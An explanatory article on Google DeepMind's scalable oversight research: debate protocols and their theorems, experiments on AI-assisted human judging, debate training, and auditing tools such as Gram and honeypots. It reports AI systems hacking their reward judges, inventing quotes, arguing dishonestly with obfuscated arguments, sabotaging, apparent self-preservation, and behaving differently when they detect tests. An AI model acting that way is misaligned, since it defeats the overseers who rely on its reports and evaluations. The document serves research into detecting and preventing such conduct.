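
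Researchers have tried to read this kind of knowledge from a model's internal activity. Contrast-consistent search looks for an internal signal that is logically consistent, as a signal for truth would be, so it shouldn't mark both a statement and its negation as true. The signal it found sometimes separated true statements from false ones. But Shah and colleagues recount later work showing that arbitrary features can also be consistent in this way, and that in practice the method found whichever feature was most prominent in the data. They want amplified oversight to account for reasons that an AI can't express, but they have no established way to do this.

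### Raters who are biased on simple questions

Amplified oversight reduces hard questions to easier ones, on the assumption that people can answer the easier ones well. But people may favour longer answers or ones that match their own views, especially when they are tired. Asking more people reduces random errors but does not remove a bias they all share. In iterated amplification, the model would learn that bias and apply it to every subquestion.

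The definition avoids this problem in theory, since a person with unlimited ability to reflect would presumably notice the bias. Real raters don't have that ability, and AI help can give them a new bias. Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* found that raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation and confidence.

Shah and colleagues suggest either avoiding situations where bias is extreme or modelling and correcting for the bias. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a developer can adjust for that. But the developer first has to know that the answers are equally good, which is difficult for the questions where people need help.

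Reflection might not settle disagreements about values either. Two lawyers could agree on every fact about a contract and still disagree about how much risk the client should take. Leike and colleagues explicitly excluded from their proposal the question of whose preferences an AI should follow, and the definition of amplified oversight doesn't resolve it.

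## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

Shah and colleagues say they concentrate on debate because researchers can prove theorems about its rules before superhuman AI exists and can already test some of those rules on language models. An AI that explains its own answer might give a convincing explanation in bad faith, but in a debate another AI can win by exposing the bad faith. According to Shah and Farquhar, Google DeepMind had not published its recent debate experiments by July 2026, and its published work on debate protocols is mostly theoretical.

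### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method at OpenAI. A debate has five steps:

1. Two AI debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for example the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training makes each debater better at winning.

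After training, the AI can simply answer questions without debating them.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have picked Alaska for a bad reason, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. This keeps the debate short, since it follows one line of argument instead of fully comparing the three places.

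Debate depends on whether, in Irving and colleagues' words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater's best way to win should be to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie. Otherwise, training rewards whichever debater lies more convincingly.

### What a limited judge can settle

Suppose Alice says that there are 82,026 prime numbers below 1,048,576, one more than the true count. Alice has to split the total into a count for the lower half of the range and a count for the upper half. Because the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The tree of possible debates has about a million end points, but the judge reads only one path of 20 steps, does one addition at each step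 and tests a single number.

A computer could easily count these primes without a debate. But if the range covered all numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the debate would take only 200 steps, while the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^100 steps.

Complexity theory describes which problems a judge could settle with the help of debate. A polynomial-time judge is one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. If a single AI offers a solution, this judge can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Debate lets the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially long. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.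 Even a beginner can judge a debate about who is winning at Go, because the debaters can play the game out and the beginner only has to count the score.

The judge doesn't need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one debater, Alice, writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation and the other, Bob, points to one that is wrong. The judge reads only which step Bob chose, Alice's result for it and its two inputs. For a calculation of s steps, that is at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps.

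These results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the prime example, Bob has to know which half contains the error. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only" and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Cross-examination

Because the judge sees only one path through the argument, a dishonest debater can give contradictory answers on different paths. In a debate about a contract, Alice might say that the word "affiliate" includes the client's parent company if Bob asks about payments, but excludes it if Bob asks about liability. Either answer could be convincing on its own, and the judge would hear only one.

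Barnes and Christiano describe a remedy called cross-examination in *Debate update*. The organizers save a copy of Alice at the time of a statement, and Bob can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't pick whichever meaning is convenient. Alice must either settle all the details in advance, which lets Bob attack the false one, or risk a contradiction that Bob can show the judge.

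With cross-examination, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in NEXP. The argument for the right answer to such a problem may be exponentially long, provided each step is easy to check. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Honest debaters with limited computing power

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras dropped that assumption for the honest debater in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocol, the honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

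However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For the 20-level tree, this means writing out all of its roughly one million end points. The judge still checks very little, and in some versions a single human judgement is enough.

An AI that wrote a proposed change to a large program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be infeasible even when the AI's own reasoning was short, because the version a person can follow may be vastly longer. Researchers therefore still want debates that explore only part of the argument.

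### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found a serious problem with those debates. Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion using an argument that depends on 100 sub-claims. One of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Even if Bob is certain that the conclusion is wrong, he has to challenge a sub-claim at random, which exposes the error 1% of the time. Alice wins the other 99% of debates, so training rewards her for arguing for a false conclusion.

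Bob would need about 300 debates to have a 95% chance of finding the false sub-claim. If Alice splits each sub-claim into another 100 and hides the error again, Bob's chance in a single debate falls to one in 10,000.

For example, a quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice can still claim that it is prime, divide the smaller numbers into 100 ranges and say of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these statements is false, but to find it Bob would have to factor the number. The security of RSA encryption depends on this being infeasible.

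Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because Bob could explain why factors are so hard to find. Their experiments with human debaters were more worrying. They thought that for every physics question they had studied, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument that looked just like an honest one.

A debater can pick a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right but has only about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argue for it, and repeat this many times. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten is false, and the debater doesn't need to know which one.

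The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest critic could claim that a sound argument probably contains a mistake somewhere. In one physics argument, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, a level of confidence that Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because overturning it would take many errors.

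### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, now only gives a probability for each sub-claim and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that sub-claim until a person can judge the answer directly.

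Alice earns more the further off Bob's probability is, but loses by the same measure after getting the direction wrong. In the example with 100 sub-claims, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each sub-claim then has a 99% probability of being true. Suppose a person judges the sub-claims directly, and Alice picks one at random and says that 99% is too low. Alice gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case:

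0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Saying that 99% is too high also gives Alice no reward on average. She could gain only by knowing where the error is, so obfuscation no longer helps her. Alice also gets a reward at the start if Bob's estimate agrees with the original answer, but Bob can assign a low probability to a false answer.

Bob might also lie by giving a low probability to a true claim. An honest Alice then follows Bob's largest error down the tree. Bob can repeat the error until a person catches it, or switch to the truth and contradict an earlier estimate. Either way, Alice earns a reward, and the rewards grow from round to round so that this one outweighs earlier losses.

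### What the theorem needs

This protection for an honest Alice works only if the argument is stable. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true, but Bob says one is false and gives each a 99% chance of being true. Each probability is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can earn very little by correcting any of them, even though Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion. Under these rules, her sound but unstable argument looks the same as an obfuscated one.

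Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure an argument's stability with a number ρ, which is smaller for more stable arguments. If each sub-claim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ · ε. For an argument that needs all of its 100 sub-claims to be true, ρ is 100. But suppose the conclusion is that most published studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. To overturn it, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supportive ones, so ρ is only 4.

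The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. Under the corrected theorem, Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly if training reaches the right equilibrium and if, for nearly all questions, Alice has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim in it. If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. They suggest that debaters could instead prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

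The guarantee has other limits:

- It holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still get an individual question wrong.
- Alice can use only a few sub-claims at a time. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per step. For 100 sub-claims that factor is about 2 × 10^90, so the simple example above lies far outside the range where the general theorem is useful.
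- The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs access to the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy.

### Why better rules may not be enough

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that removes some of these limits. Alice states which sub-claims are true, and Bob checks whether the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them. If it does, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

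If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim and the claim is false, Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a paper that Alice misreported. If Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single misreported paper could change the outcome. Bob would have to check all 50, so Alice loses even if her count is correct.

This protocol works for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels in the tree. With three levels, 99 sub-claims per step and a ρ of 4, the probability is at least 1 in 64. Checking the full tree would take 970,299 judgements.

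Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can use only the answers people give. If a tree has 20 levels and both halves have to be true at every split, ρ is 2 and ρ^d is about a million, which is no better than checking every end point. The judge in the prime example could finish in 20 steps only because Bob knew which half was wrong.

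Stability also matters without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of which tells the truth. They show that a single AI can prove a result to a judge who checks only a few human judgements. One of their two methods requires stability, meaning that the result would stay the same if a small share of those judgements were wrong. The other requires the source of the answers to have a special algebraic structure, and it is hard to imagine that human judgement has one.

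### Real judges and real models

The theorems assume that people answer the final, simple questions correctly and that the debaters play well. Real judges have biases that AI systems may learn to exploit, a problem that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls judge hacking. Debate doesn't reliably help AI judges. In one comparison from the same paper, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop was not statistically significant. Training might also fail to find the honest strategy even if it is the best one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should therefore be central to research on scalable oversight.

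Defenders of the theory can reply that it helps researchers find bad rules before using them to train powerful systems. If a lie wins under ideal conditions, there is little reason to expect the same rules to work better with tired judges and imperfect debaters. Researchers had raised the general problem behind obfuscated arguments several years before Barnes and Christiano saw it in debates between people.

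Stable arguments also tolerate some random mistakes by the judge. Suppose the judge gets 5% of simple questions wrong and Bob challenges one sub-claim at random. An honest Alice with 100 true sub-claims would lose 5% of debates, and a dishonest Alice with one false sub-claim among the 100 would lose 5.9%. Such a small difference makes a poor training signal. If a quarter of the sub-claims Bob might pick are false, as in the example with the papers, the dishonest Alice loses 27.5% of debates.

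Mistakes that judges make consistently are much harder to deal with. A dishonest debater could learn which questions people get wrong and steer the debate towards them. Repeating the debate would then produce the same wrong verdict. Steering might be especially easy in prover-estimator debate, because Alice chooses which sub-claim to pursue. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error as an open problem, along with the possibility that debaters hide information in the sub-claims.

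## Experiments on whether AI help improves human judgement

To test whether AI help makes people better judges, researchers need questions that are too hard for the judges but whose answers the researchers already know. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest kind of help, letting people chat with an unreliable language model. The participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided. Most later experiments on debate put the judge at a disadvantage to the AI, either by hiding a text from the judge or by using a weaker AI model as the judge.

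### Hidden stories and weaker judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the most encouraging early result. Two AI debaters who could read a short story argued over a question about it before a judge who couldn't read it. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without the debate, and AI judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges identify the correct answers.

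Google DeepMind then ran a broader test with AI judges only. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added maths, coding, logic and questions about images. On every task, debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. But consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a randomly assigned answer, because a judge who simply trusts it will be right half the time. Against the tougher comparison of a judge who answers alone, debate helped when the judge couldn't see the text and gave mixed results when nothing was hidden.

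The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A judge who hasn't read the story learns something from every accurate quote, even if the argument around it is poor. But a judge checking a maths solution already has the whole problem, so the debaters can only add reasoning, which the judge may be unable to assess. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks once judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence. They don't claim that this explains the whole difference, since the rules, tasks and judges also varied.

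In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters to win, which raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. The judge again couldn't see the story. In an earlier experiment, an AI judge had agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, so the team trained a better-calibrated judge. Even with this judge, accuracy rose significantly with the skill of the arguing AI only in debate.

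In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested critique with CriticGPT, a model that finds bugs in code. People working with CriticGPT were no more accurate than the model alone. The raters could see all of the code, so CriticGPT couldn't draw on text hidden from them. Elasky and colleagues note that such critics sometimes invent problems. They also cite work in which larger models became better critics but gave answers that were harder to criticize, so it isn't obvious whether critics or the models they criticize will gain the advantage as models improve.

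### Checking facts with AI help

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* tested ordinary online workers on the more practical task of deciding whether a sentence written by a chatbot is accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels.

The company also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotes, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used how often the valid runs agreed as its confidence.

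The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which is about 30 more sentences right than with the AI alone.

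The next step was to help people with the sentences that the AI found hard. The researchers gave nine groups different parts of the AI's output and compared them with an unaided group. These are some of the results for individual raters:

| What raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 hard sentences |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% |
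| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% |
| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% |

Only the group with search results and quotes did significantly better than the unaided group. On sentences where the AI's verdict was right, quotes raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised it to 86%. On sentences where the AI was wrong, raters with quotes were 64.0% accurate, about the same as unaided raters at 61.5%. The overall figures imply that raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts got only about 45% of these sentences right.

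People over-relied on the AI, adopting mistakes that they would often have avoided alone. Several warnings that the AI could be wrong didn't prevent this, nor did showing the AI's confidence or offering a bonus for accuracy.

Shah and Farquhar write that this overtrust can reduce overall accuracy. The evidence of harm is much stronger for sentences that the AI got wrong than for accuracy overall. In this round, raters who saw the full output did no worse overall than unaided raters. They did worse than the group with quotes, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

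The opposing fact-checks were a weak test of debate. The AI hadn't learned to argue both sides, and neither side could reply to the other. The fact-checks also gave raters twice as much to read as the next-longest kind of help, and raters may have ignored them.

The researchers then combined the AI's confident ratings with majority votes from people who saw search results and quotes. This gave the study's best result, 91.3%. They later repeated the comparison with raters who had more practice:

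| Who rated the 280 hard sentences | Overall accuracy, earlier rounds | Overall accuracy, later round |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Unaided people | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| People with search results and quotes | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| People with the AI's full output | – | 88.9% |

The gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may reflect raters' experience rather than the quotes, because the unaided ratings came from the first round and the round with quotes was open to people who had already taken part. Among practised raters in the later round, quotes made almost no difference. Seeing the full output lowered individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Combining people and AI still beat the AI alone, although the researchers had chosen the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the benefit.

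### Assisted rating on other tasks

Rishub Jain, who co-led the Google DeepMind study, later led two follow-ups on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on science, long texts, factual accuracy and deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and a majority vote of people answered 49.9% correctly. Combining them gave 69.3%, about four more correct answers out of 952 than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

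Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. On questions the AI got wrong, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

Splitting questions into subtasks helped with reading and fact-finding but not with detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the subtasks focused on what a conversation was about instead of whether the AI was deceiving anyone. This result is discouraging for iterated amplification, which depends on useful subquestions, though the AI that chose them here had not been trained to do so.

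The second follow-up found more room for improvement. Unaided groups of three got 62.5% of the questions right and a Claude Sonnet model got 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Shi and colleagues calculated that someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have got 78.0%. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of ratings. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the human-AI mixture averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone.

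Groups that saw the AI's candidate answers corrected fewer of its mistakes, even though the answers were shown in random order without the AI's ranking. In a lie-detection dataset, when the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong but the correct answer was on the list, raters who chose from the list picked the correct one only 11% of the time. Groups shown the candidate answers recognized 81.2% of detailed unsafe plans for AI agents as unsafe, compared with 89.7% for unaided groups.

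Neither follow-up tested the most successful approach from the fact-checking study, which was to show quotes without the verdict. Both showed people the AI's answers, and the assistants that Shi and colleagues used couldn't search the web. The follow-ups' results are strong evidence against giving raters an AI's answer and relying on them to catch its mistakes, but they don't show whether evidence alone would help on these tasks.

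### Debates with nothing hidden

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives the best recent evidence that debate can help people even when the debaters have no secret text. Its human experiments involved 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate and chose again.

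Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy changed from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant difference. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when several people had a weighted vote after a debate.

A few hundred words of argument produced real gains, but guessing would give 50% accuracy. The experiment deliberately included many people who started with a false belief about the topic, so much of the improvement came from correcting those beliefs. A supervisor who is right 58% of the time would still give a very noisy training signal.

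AI judges benefited much less consistently, which matters because many debate experiments use them as stand-ins for people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that, on claims about Covid and climate, a confidently wrong adviser sharply lowered the accuracy of AI judges. Debate lowered it less, although the order of the speakers could affect the verdict.

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions in which an AI judge does benefit from AI help. One model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with only the model that wrote the answer, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two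 pairings.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking them. This extends the explanation for the earlier disagreement by suggesting that debaters don't need a hidden text if they have an ability the judge lacks, though with only five pairings this is still a promising hypothesis. Removing the rebuttals didn't change the results, so a single critique may give most of the benefit in fewer steps.

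A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, an online discussion of the study, objected that this setup isn't adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed. The critic may side with the first model and both can win, so the setup can't show whether the models stay honest when each is rewarded for beating the other.

### Training models through debate

Debate is meant to shape what a model learns, so a more direct test is to train a model with it. Google DeepMind had not yet published its recent debate experiments in July 2026, but it released results a month later in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

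Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The reward came from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training and wasn't given the correct answers. In one version, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the other, the model also acted as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

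Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% with training on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The critic helped more after the peak. Without it, the judge approved more and more solutions while accuracy fell. The model had learned to write comments in the judge's voice, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is valuable because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

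The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting objections to at most 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotes from the solution. Letting the first model reply restored accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think training through debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

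*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* reports a similar problem with smaller models. Answers to maths problems improved during training, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones because the critic attacked everything in harsh language. Some critics first called a solution correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply. So debate can improve the answers while making the judge's verdicts worse. This might be acceptable if developers only want the answers, but it is a serious problem if they also rely on the verdicts.

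Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) simulated training by sampling many answers and critiques and favouring the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally helped, but optimizing it made almost no difference. Google DeepMind, however, found that critics that didn't learn alongside the model were no better than no critic. Arcadia's main tests used only 28 questions, and its simulation applied less pressure than real training, so it may have stopped before an untrained critic became easy to fool.

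### How far the stand-ins resemble superhuman AI

When a debate experiment hides a story from the judge, debaters can make up for the judge's disadvantage by quoting the story. A judge overseeing a superhuman system might have every relevant document and still not understand why a conclusion follows. Success with hidden stories therefore shows that debaters can bring out useful evidence, but not that they can make difficult reasoning understandable.

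Weak AI judges avoid this problem but introduce others. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, so the judge may have understood the arguments more easily than a person would understand those of a superhuman AI. The results could also understate how much debate helps people, since debates on science topics improved people's judgements but often didn't improve those of AI judges. If developers use each generation of models to judge the next, as Google DeepMind considers plausible, an experiment with a weak AI judge is a fairly realistic test of that step, but it doesn't show whether people can oversee the whole chain.

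The need for known answers is harder to avoid. Researchers can measure accuracy on maths problems, but developers most need help with questions whose answers nobody can mark, such as whether an agent's research plan is sound. Persuasion might work better on those questions because judges have less to check it against. The debaters in these experiments also had no hidden goals. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instructed some models to give wrong answers, but the models soon learned during training to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The researchers call this a relatively mild test and leave experiments on models that have learned to deceive to future work.

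## AI in Google DeepMind's safety work since the 2025 paper

Google DeepMind's amplified oversight team spends most of its effort on debate, but Shah and Farquhar don't report using it to train any released Gemini model. The AI tools that the wider safety team described in July 2026 mostly measure how models behave. The team also expects its staff to write code with AI. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say that candidates may use coding agents in every engineering interview and predict that most who refuse will fail.

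### Looking for sabotage

Gram is an automated auditing system built on Petri, the open-source tool that pressures a model to misbehave in simulated conversations. Gram looks mainly for sabotage, where a model deliberately undermines the work it is supposed to do. The team changed Petri's set-up to make the simulated situations more realistic. When a model misbehaves, Gram automatically investigates to isolate the cause.

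The same action can be alarming or fairly harmless, depending on its cause. In one case, the team investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself and found that ambiguous instructions explained its behaviour. Clearer instructions might fix that, but they wouldn't fix a model whose goal was to avoid being shut down.

Realism matters in audits because models can behave differently when they notice a test. People usually worry that a model will behave better than normal, so that the test misses a problem. An unrealistic audit can also cause false alarms. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini behaved worse in some evaluations because it took the scenario for a test of its strategic ability.

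The team doubts that automated auditing matters for the worst risks, because even a realistic audit might not catch a model that is good at hiding its goals. It has also built honeypot evaluations, which use real deployment situations to test whether a model takes a sabotaging action that an aligned model almost certainly wouldn't. Shah and Farquhar guess that these won't catch very competent schemers either, though they might catch early, clumsier ones.

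### Comparing models and rating their reasoning

In December 2025 Rob Wiblin interviewed Rohin Shah, who leads the safety team, for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Shah said a Gemini model has to meet perhaps 100 requirements at once, such as following instructions, speaking many languages and running fast. A change that makes the model safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else.

Model-comparison agents help with this problem. When a researcher changes how a model is trained, the agents compare the new version with the old one and report how its behaviour differs. Several of the team's alignment projects have already used them. They mainly save time, because researchers get feedback on a technique without designing a separate test for every possible side effect. But a comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share, and the researcher still has to decide which differences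 matter.

The team has also built an automated rater that scores how readable a model's reasoning is. Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, especially on questions easy enough to answer without it. On hard tasks the model needs the text to work out the answer, so the important steps should appear in it.

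Even if that argument is right, people might not be able to understand those steps. Models tend to reason in ordinary language because they learned from human writing, but training could change this. The team can check for this with little effort using the automated rater, which Shah and Farquhar call simple and pragmatic. The rater measures only whether the reasoning is readable, not whether it is honest.

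Models' reasoning may not remain readable. Shah's median estimate was that monitoring it would stay useful for about four or five years, which is longer than many people expect. But some new model designs do more of their reasoning internally, and Farquhar and Shah plan to work more on cases where there is no readable chain of thought. The rater could help them detect a decline in readability, but it couldn't replace the lost information.

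The company also monitors the AI agents it uses internally, and Farquhar and Shah expect safety to depend on such controls in the near future.

These tools all help with measurement, and people still decide what to study and what to change. This fits the 2025 plan, in which automated research is secondary.

### Why Google DeepMind now works on current models

Shah and Farquhar describe the field as "fully in the midgame", and the team now puts more effort into getting its methods into Gemini itself. It used to avoid problems that were priorities for the current Gemini model, because they took a lot of work and seemed poor analogies for future risks. Researchers in a newer area called Deep Alignment instead look for projects that are likely to carry over to future systems, then work with the Gemini teams to put them into production.

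The team has studied how supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, shapes Gemini's safety. It has also studied why simply filtering bad examples out of the data often fails, and has tried training models on synthetic documents written to instil good traits.

One reason for the change is that current models may be similar to the ones that will greatly accelerate AI research. If they are similar enough, methods that align today's Gemini have a good chance of working on those later models too. This seems to conflict with the hiring post from the same month, in which Farquhar and Shah write that they expect much of the work on current AI not to generalize to the systems that pose significant risks.

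These positions are compatible if Deep Alignment can identify the work that does generalize. They are also easier to reconcile because the team is usually preparing for AI with roughly human-level "raw intelligence" that speeds up research through advantages such as working faster. Such AI is a much smaller step from current models than superintelligence is.

But it could be hard to predict which methods will carry over to later models. Shah told Wiblin that small changes late in training can have big effects on whether a model is inclined to do bad things. He also argued that current models are more likely to learn to grab short-term reward than to develop ambitious long-term goals, partly because developers train them on tasks lasting at most a week. If later models learn from much longer tasks, a method's success with today's models will be weaker evidence that it will work on them. Still,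 it is more plausible that the methods will carry over than that a well-behaved Gemini will make its successor well behaved.

Another reason is that choices made now might affect how easy later models are to align. Shah and Farquhar give the example of readable reasoning, which may remain a useful source of evidence for longer if developers preserve it now. The team thinks its research has helped bring about a tentative agreement across the industry that readable reasoning is worth preserving. The possible benefit is a good reason to avoid damaging readable reasoning unnecessarily, but it is a weaker argument for Deep Alignment in general, because Shah and Farquhar give no other examples and a new model design could remove the benefit.

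The most urgent reason is that near-future Gemini models might drive AI research. That would leave little time to develop a separate method for aligning the first automated researchers, so the bootstrapping in the 2025 plan would have to start with something close to the current Gemini. This argument holds even if short timelines are unlikely, as long as they are likely enough to justify some of the team's effort. Google has recently published evidence about how far the automation of its research has gone.

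### How much of its research has Google automated?

In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, Google assessed the risks from automated AI research separately from its tests of whether the model had reached capability thresholds. The assessment starts from a threat model, an account of how the harm could come about, and then considers the overall pace of research and the parts that AI has taken over.

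Google found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the work. That wording doesn't rule out a modest speedup.

AI accounts for over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to the safety report cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

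AI can write most of the code without making research much faster, because the tasks it doesn't speed up limit the overall pace. If coding took two weeks of a ten-week project, making it ten times as fast would still leave 8.2 weeks of work. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of overall progress.

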